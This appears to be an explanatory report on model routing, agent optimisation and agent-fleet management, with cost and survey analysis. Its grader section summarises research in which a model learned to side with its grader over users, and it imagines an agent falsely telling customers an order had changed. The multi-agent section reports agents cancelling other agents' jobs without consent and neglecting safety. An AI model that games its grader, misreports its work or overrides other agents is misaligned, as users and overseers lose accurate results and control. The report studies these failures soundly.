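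Any program that tries many versions and keeps the best one tends to overestimate how good that version is. Suppose the optimizer writes 20 candidates for the shop's agent, all of which succeed 70% of the time and none of which is better than the current version. The shop tests each candidate on 50 separate cases.

A single score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, so scores of 64% or 76% would be unremarkable. With 20 candidates, there is an 81% chance that at least one reaches 80%. The best score will be near 82% on average, so the shop would typically see an improvement of about 12 points where there was none.

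More candidates make the error worse, and more cases make it smaller. The table shows the best score to expect when every candidate really succeeds 70% of the time:

| Candidates | 50 cases each | 200 cases each | 1,000 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 74% | 72% |
| 20 | 82% | 76% | 73% |
| 100 | 85% | 78% | 74% |

A small test can also rank the wrong candidate first. Suppose 19 of the 20 candidates succeed 70% of the time and one succeeds 76% of the time. The best candidate scores highest only about one time in five if each is tested on 50 cases, but nearly always if each is tested on 1,000.

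Decision theorists have long known about this error, which Smith and Winkler called the "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) cites that paper in its study of perfect choosers. The error also affects research on routers. For example, Li and colleagues report each router's highest accuracy across its settings, so part of the 4% gain could be luck. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* examines how much of a gain researchers can still certify after trying many models and routers.

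The solution is to test the winner on new cases that weren't used to choose it. In the example, the candidate that scored 82% would score about 70% on average in the new test, and the apparent improvement would disappear. If the candidate were really better, most of its true advantage would remain. The optimizer can try any number of candidates, as long as the new cases aren't used in the search.

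The shop has to use the fresh cases only once. If the winner fails and the developer tries the second-best candidate on the same cases, then the third, those cases have become part of the selection. The shop also needs enough fresh cases, because a score from only 50 has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The shop would need about 1,250 cases for each version to reliably detect a real improvement from 70% to 75%.

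Running both versions on the same cases reduces that number, because neither can benefit from an easier set. Foundry also tests all its candidates on the same conversations, so the true error in comparing them may be smaller than in the table. But if those conversations are unusual, every candidate will adapt to the same peculiarities. Foundry's separate validation group helps with this, but it is no longer an independent check once the optimizer uses it to rank several candidates. The shop should therefore trust the final test on unused conversations, which Microsoft recommends for hosted agents.

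### When a model learns to please its grader

More test cases can't correct a grader that rewards the wrong thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) studies whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its users want or what it believes its grader will reward.

The two are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a researcher teaches a model that its grader prefers a particular style of code, and the model starts to write in that style. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like the style too.

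Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They trained the model on invented documents in which the grader's criteria conflicted with what users or developers wanted, then checked which side the model took. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

The experiment used one model in artificial conditions, and it doesn't show how often such behaviour would affect a real customer. It is most relevant to those who use Foundry's Programmed Training for reinforcement learning. If the shop's grader rewarded messages that sounded reassuring, a model could learn to tell customers that an order had changed when it hadn't.

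Agent Optimizer rewrites instructions without changing the model's weights, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. But selecting among candidate instructions can have a similar effect. If one candidate happens to make the agent sound more certain, and the grader gives higher scores to answers that sound certain, that candidate will win even though no model has been trained on those scores.

In both cases, the shop should base as much of the score as possible on facts that the agent's wording can't change, such as the final state of the test order. It should also keep a second check that neither the search nor the training uses. For example, the returns manager could read a random sample of conversations from the old and new versions without knowing which was which. If the grader's scores rose but the manager saw no improvement, the shop should suspect that the changes had raised the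 agent's score without improving its work.

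## Why commentators see a move to managing many specialised models

Many commentators treat routing as part of a lasting change in how companies use AI, although most routers have done little better than chance in controlled tests. In *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, Smith (2026) wrote for DevOps.com that Microsoft is betting on affordable, task-specific models, which software teams need more than frontier performance on every coding job. He reads the router, sandboxes and central governance as signs that companies will stop treating AI coding as one more developer tool and start managing it as infrastructure.

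Smith calls the cheap models a bet, which leaves open whether they will succeed. Surveys and company accounts offer some evidence, but many come from firms with something to sell.

### Who shares this reading

Kilo, which makes a coding tool with its own router, published *Microsoft’s MAI Routing Is a Signal for How Model Selection Settles* in July, after Nadella described how Microsoft uses its MAI models. According to Kilo, Microsoft now sends some work in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook to its own smaller models. Microsoft sets a minimum quality for each kind of task, uses the cheapest model that meets it and passes harder cases to frontier models. Kilo argues that few companies can train models like Microsoft's, but any company can measure quality task by task and stop paying frontier prices where it doesn't need to.

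Kilo reports that, on its own benchmark, its router completes 71% as many tasks as a frontier model at 72% lower cost. If the frontier model completed 80 tasks out of 100, the router would complete about 57. Each completed task would cost about 39% as much, but someone would have to deal with about 23 more failures.

The analyst firm IDC (2025) recommended routing a year before Ignite 2026, arguing that today's best model might not be the best in six months, or even next month. Deloitte's *The next tech infrastructure advantage is intelligence orchestration* proposes a single control plane for a company's models, agents and governance. Deloitte doesn't depend on selling a router, but companies hire consultancies like it to carry out projects of this kind.

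### Two kinds of fleet

The word "fleet" can cause confusion because it is used for both agents and models. Foundry's Fleet view lists agents, while *State of AI Engineering*, from the monitoring software vendor Datadog, uses "model fleets" for the models a company runs.

Microsoft designed its registry, identities, gateway and budgets to manage agent fleets, which are large numbers of agents under one administration. A model fleet is a set of specialised models that together do the work of one strong model. Microsoft also sells the parts for model fleets, but the claim that companies are moving to them is an inference from prices and the existence of routers.

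A company can have many agents without many models, or the reverse. If the clothing shop ran 100 agents on Claude Opus 5.5, it would need central controls but no router. If it ran a single agent that used six models, it would have little use for a registry.

### Why routine work may move to cheaper models

Much of an agent's work is repetitive, and some companies already assign it to small models by hand. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Upwork, a freelance marketplace, uses small, tuned models to match people to jobs and larger ones for open-ended work. Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheaper model to select the relevant context and then sends the prompt to a larger one. In both cases, the engineers know in advance which work is routine, so they don't need a router to estimate how hard each request is.

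Companies are also paying more attention to price. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 23% of organisations named the cost per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure in September, up from 11% in August.

Another argument is that the ranking of models changes too quickly for people to follow. Replit, whose users build software by describing what they want, writes in *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026) that the best model can change from week to week and from task to task. In August, Replit made its router available to all users, and a company's administrators can limit it to approved models. Replit reports that the router matches the quality of its earlier Max Mode at 65% lower cost. Because the comparison is only with Max Mode, it doesn't show whether one well-chosen cheaper model would have saved as much.

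Many other firms have built routers. InfoQ reports that Cloudflare's is in public beta. The open-source Agent Router began as an AI gateway based on Envoy, a program that manages network traffic. It now has a new name and the support of a new foundation. Its backers want to attract developers who experiment with models as well as the teams that govern them (Branscombe, 2026, *As demand for model routing intensifies, Agent Router is the open-source alternative*).

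Databricks, Palantir and Cognition also sell routers, according to Wallstreetcn's *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, a Chinese report based partly on The Information's coverage. With Palantir's tool, the construction company McCarthy Building used 60% fewer tokens in a quarter than a year earlier. But the tool also adjusts prompts and prevents duplicate requests, so routing may explain only part of the reduction. Their sale of routers shows that these firms expect demand, but figures on how many customers use them would be stronger evidence of a move to many models.

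### Why a company might keep one strong model

Manifest, which sells an AI gateway, launched a model router in March 2026 and decided to remove it after four months and 7,000 users. Perez (2026), in *Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours*, explains that a prompt often doesn't show how hard a task is. A request to improve a project's tests is easy for a personal website and extremely hard for the Linux kernel, and the difficulty may become clear only after an agent opens the files. Engineers also found it harder to predict how their software would behave when the model kept changing.

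Perez had a commercial reason to keep the router, which makes his account more credible. However, Manifest's router sorted requests into four fixed levels of complexity, and LiteLLM's rule-based router also did poorly in its test. Both were simple routers, so their poor results don't show that a more sophisticated one would fail.

Michelin's choice of default model shows that a company can move routine work to a small model without a router. In September, its administrators changed the default for new GitHub Copilot chats from Auto, which selects a model automatically, to GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two cheapest models in the company's catalogue. *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default* (Masseboeuf, 2026) describes the test before this change, in which Masseboeuf sent Auto about 700 requests over three days and studied its routing records. GitHub has since added three tiers to Auto,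 so Michelin might reach a different decision today.

#### Effort settings and falling prices

A developer can also keep one strong model and vary its reasoning effort, using little to label a message and more to settle the discount question. The shop would then only need to learn how one model behaves. But lower effort mainly saves output tokens. The order-change agent sends 57,000 input tokens over twelve calls, and the shop would pay the strong model's price for all of them, whatever the effort setting.

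Frontier models are getting cheaper, but not yet by enough to remove the incentive to mix models. Marshall reports that Anthropic cut its price by 20% when it replaced an earlier model with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The new model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, eight times the list price of MAI-Code-2. Mixing models saved the shop 67.5% in the twelve-call example. If the frontier price fell by 20% and other prices stayed the same, the saving would still be about 66%.

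Caching may be a better place to start. Datadog found that instructions repeated from call to call, such as company policies and guidance on tools, made up 69% of its customers' input tokens, but only 28% of calls to models that support caching reused any stored text. Perez puts the discount on stored text at 75% to 90%. If an application with Datadog's average mix cached nothing, storing those instructions could therefore cut its input bill by roughly 52% to 62%, ignoring the cost of storing them the first time. That is close to the saving from routing in the shop's example, and caching doesn't change the model or reduce quality.

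Routing can also cancel out the savings from caching. GitHub's *auto model selection* reports that switching models mid-session raised costs. Copilot's task-based model selection is generally available for chat in Visual Studio Code.

#### The cost of testing another model

Marshall's article gives the best figures on what a change of model costs. In October, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working application during the past year. Among those companies:

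- 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month.
- 13% found the change almost effortless.
- 55% got equal or better performance from the new model.
- 45% had to rework the application after performance dropped, or went back to the old model.

The survey didn't cover whether companies used a gateway or whether the new model was cheaper. It was also about replacing one model with another, while a router may use several at once. But in both cases, the likely cause is that engineers write prompts, tools and tests around one model's behaviour, and another model may respond differently to them.

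Specialisation can add to this work. PayPal fine-tunes models (trains them further on its own examples) less than it used to, partly because it has to repeat the fine-tuning for each new model.

Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much a company spends on models. Suppose a change takes one engineer three weeks at $60 an hour, or $7,200, and cuts the model bill by two-thirds. A company that spends $1,000 a month would need about 11 months to recover the cost, and a better model might appear before then. A company that spends $100,000 a month would recover it in about three days. This may be why the clearest successes come from large users such as Microsoft, and it suggests small companies should be slower to copy them.

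#### Microsoft's interest in the router's choices

Microsoft runs the router and also sells some of the models the router can choose. It could earn more by sending a request to one of its own MAI models than to an equally good competing model. In the first routing record that Masseboeuf prints, Copilot sent a trivial question to MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the only candidate listed. A neutral router might also pick a very cheap model for a trivial question, so this record isn't evidence of bias.

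Customers can check a Foundry router for bias by excluding MAI models and comparing the results. They should use their own prompts and include a competitor's cheap model in the comparison. Microsoft also publishes open-source software for evaluating the router.

### Eisele's conditions for trusting a router

Markus Eisele, who works on software tools at IBM, is open to automatic model selection but wants some control over it. In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say* (Eisele, 2026), he hopes routing will spare him routine decisions and make his budget last longer. But he points out that repeated explanations and corrections can use up both his time and the savings from a cheap model.

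His example is a program that creates duplicate orders after a request times out. Finding the setting that controls repeated requests may be easy, but working out what happened after the receiving system saved the first order takes more investigation. A stronger model won't help if it lacks the right code and tools.

Foundry's router goes some way towards meeting his conditions:

| What Eisele wants | What Foundry offers | What is still missing |
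|---|---|---|
| To see the choice of model | The model's name in each response | The predictions behind the choice |
| To influence the choice | Routing modes, subsets and, in preview, per-request controls | A control for the person using the application, unless its developer adds one |
| To compare the cost of reaching an acceptable change | Token use and costs in traces | A record of which changes people accepted |
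| To inspect what the assistant read, checked and assumed | Traces of model and tool calls | A reliable account of its assumptions |
| To ask for a stronger model when work gets stuck | Direct access to a chosen model | A way to recognise that work is stuck |

Eisele points to SWE-Router, a research system whose design may help when work gets stuck. A cheaper model explores the problem for a few turns before the router decides whether to continue with it or switch to a stronger one. This partly answers Perez's objection, because the router can base its decision on what the agent finds. But the stronger model starts again from the original prompt, so the user pays for the exploration even when it produces nothing useful.

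His conditions also fit what sellers admit about their products' limits. Tetrate's technology chief told a VentureBeat event in October that the company's router isn't "fully there" in matching models to tasks. According to Marshall, Tetrate's customers try the router with one team and make it the default only if quality holds and costs fall.

### How many models companies use

Datadog's records from more than 1,000 customers appear to support the idea of a model fleet. Over 70% of organisations use three or more models, and the share using more than six has nearly doubled.

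However, companies may have several models because they haven't removed the old ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of customers in its first month, but in March 2026, 19% still used Sonnet 4.5 and 22% still used GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also the most common model in the requests Datadog examined, although OpenAI had already withdrawn it from ChatGPT. A count of models therefore doesn't show whether a company chose each one for a particular task or just kept old ones. In VentureBeat's September survey, 27% of respondents couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

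However, Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates that frontier labs received 69% of what companies spent on using AI, up from 50% a year earlier. Open-source models accounted for 19% of usage, up from 11%, but only 4% of spending. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, whose share of spending on model access rose from 40% to 55%.

These figures don't settle the question, because frontier labs also sell small models. A company that moved all its routine calls from Claude Opus to Claude Haiku would still count as a customer of a frontier lab. The choice of measure also matters, because cheap models could handle many calls and barely appear in a study of spending. If Menlo's usage and spending shares cover the same market, a unit of open-source use costs about 18% as much as a unit of other use.

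The share of calls that go to small models would be a better test, but the available figures cover only one router. OpenRouter's automatic router picks Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and the stronger GPT-5.5 about 10% of the time, according to Wallstreetcn. Its users chose automatic routing and could set the balance between cost and quality, so they may not resemble other customers. No published figures were found for how many companies use Foundry's router or what share of its calls goes to small models.

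### How much control companies have over their agents

The case for managing an agent fleet is better supported, since companies are using more agents. In a McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The need for central administration may therefore be growing mainly at large companies.

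In an August survey, 21% of companies couldn't stop a runaway agent's spending in real time (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). The median company used three platforms for running agents, partly because companies don't fully trust any single supplier. Microsoft was the most common main platform, while Anthropic led among the platforms companies were considering next. Using three platforms gives a company a stronger reason to want one registry, but also a reason to hesitate before letting one of the three suppliers run it.

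Companies have also become more cautious about letting agents act alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, compared two monthly surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that allowed some changes to working systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A different mix of respondents could explain part of this sudden fall, but the fall does not support the idea that companies are ready to remove people from the process.

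Microsoft counts 50 million agents in Agent 365, so companies are registering agents, but there appears to be no public figure for the share of a typical company's agents that its registry includes. An administrator would need that figure to know how many agents the controls miss.

### When agents have to work together

Datadog found that 59% of requests to agent applications led to only one service call, and concludes that most agents are still single, self-contained programs. Companies that do combine agents may find that a registry and permissions don't make the agents work well together.

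*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how far to put safety before cost.

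With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower, and with Sonnet 4.6 only about one point lower. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

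Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. The programmers tended to keep to their own parts, so they tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix a danger they noticed. These behaviours accounted for an estimated 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The estimate is statistical and relies on labels from another Claude model that knew how each run had ended. On the news task, the link was consistent for only one model.

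Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent allowed to change any part of the program. If the shop divided order changes among order, payment and delivery agents, each might do its part correctly without checking whether the warehouse had already packed the jacket. Agent 365 can show who owns each agent, but the shop still has to make someone responsible for the finished order.

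*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator acting for everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team whose agents could exchange messages achieved 30%, and a team whose agents couldn't communicate achieved 7%.

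Larger teams did worse partly because many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while those based on Opus 5 never did.

In another setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and bookings. Special requests were nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading them. When the researchers reran failed cases, teams based on Opus 5 honoured the request 46% of the time with no changes and 73% of the time when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Putting one agent in charge of the order made almost no difference.

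The remedy also depends on the task. Urgent patients in a simulated clinic did worse with separate agents than with a coordinator, but clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Separate agents can therefore work well with the right rules. Both studies tested agents that shared work or resources, and Srinivasan and colleagues used one model throughout each team, so their results can't show whether mixing specialised models would do better or worse.

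Agents that share a spending limit in Foundry could use it up before finishing the most important job, much as in the token budget experiment. Paliskara and colleagues improved their teams' results by adding a lead agent and telling it to rank the jobs by value. These teams did better than the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen.
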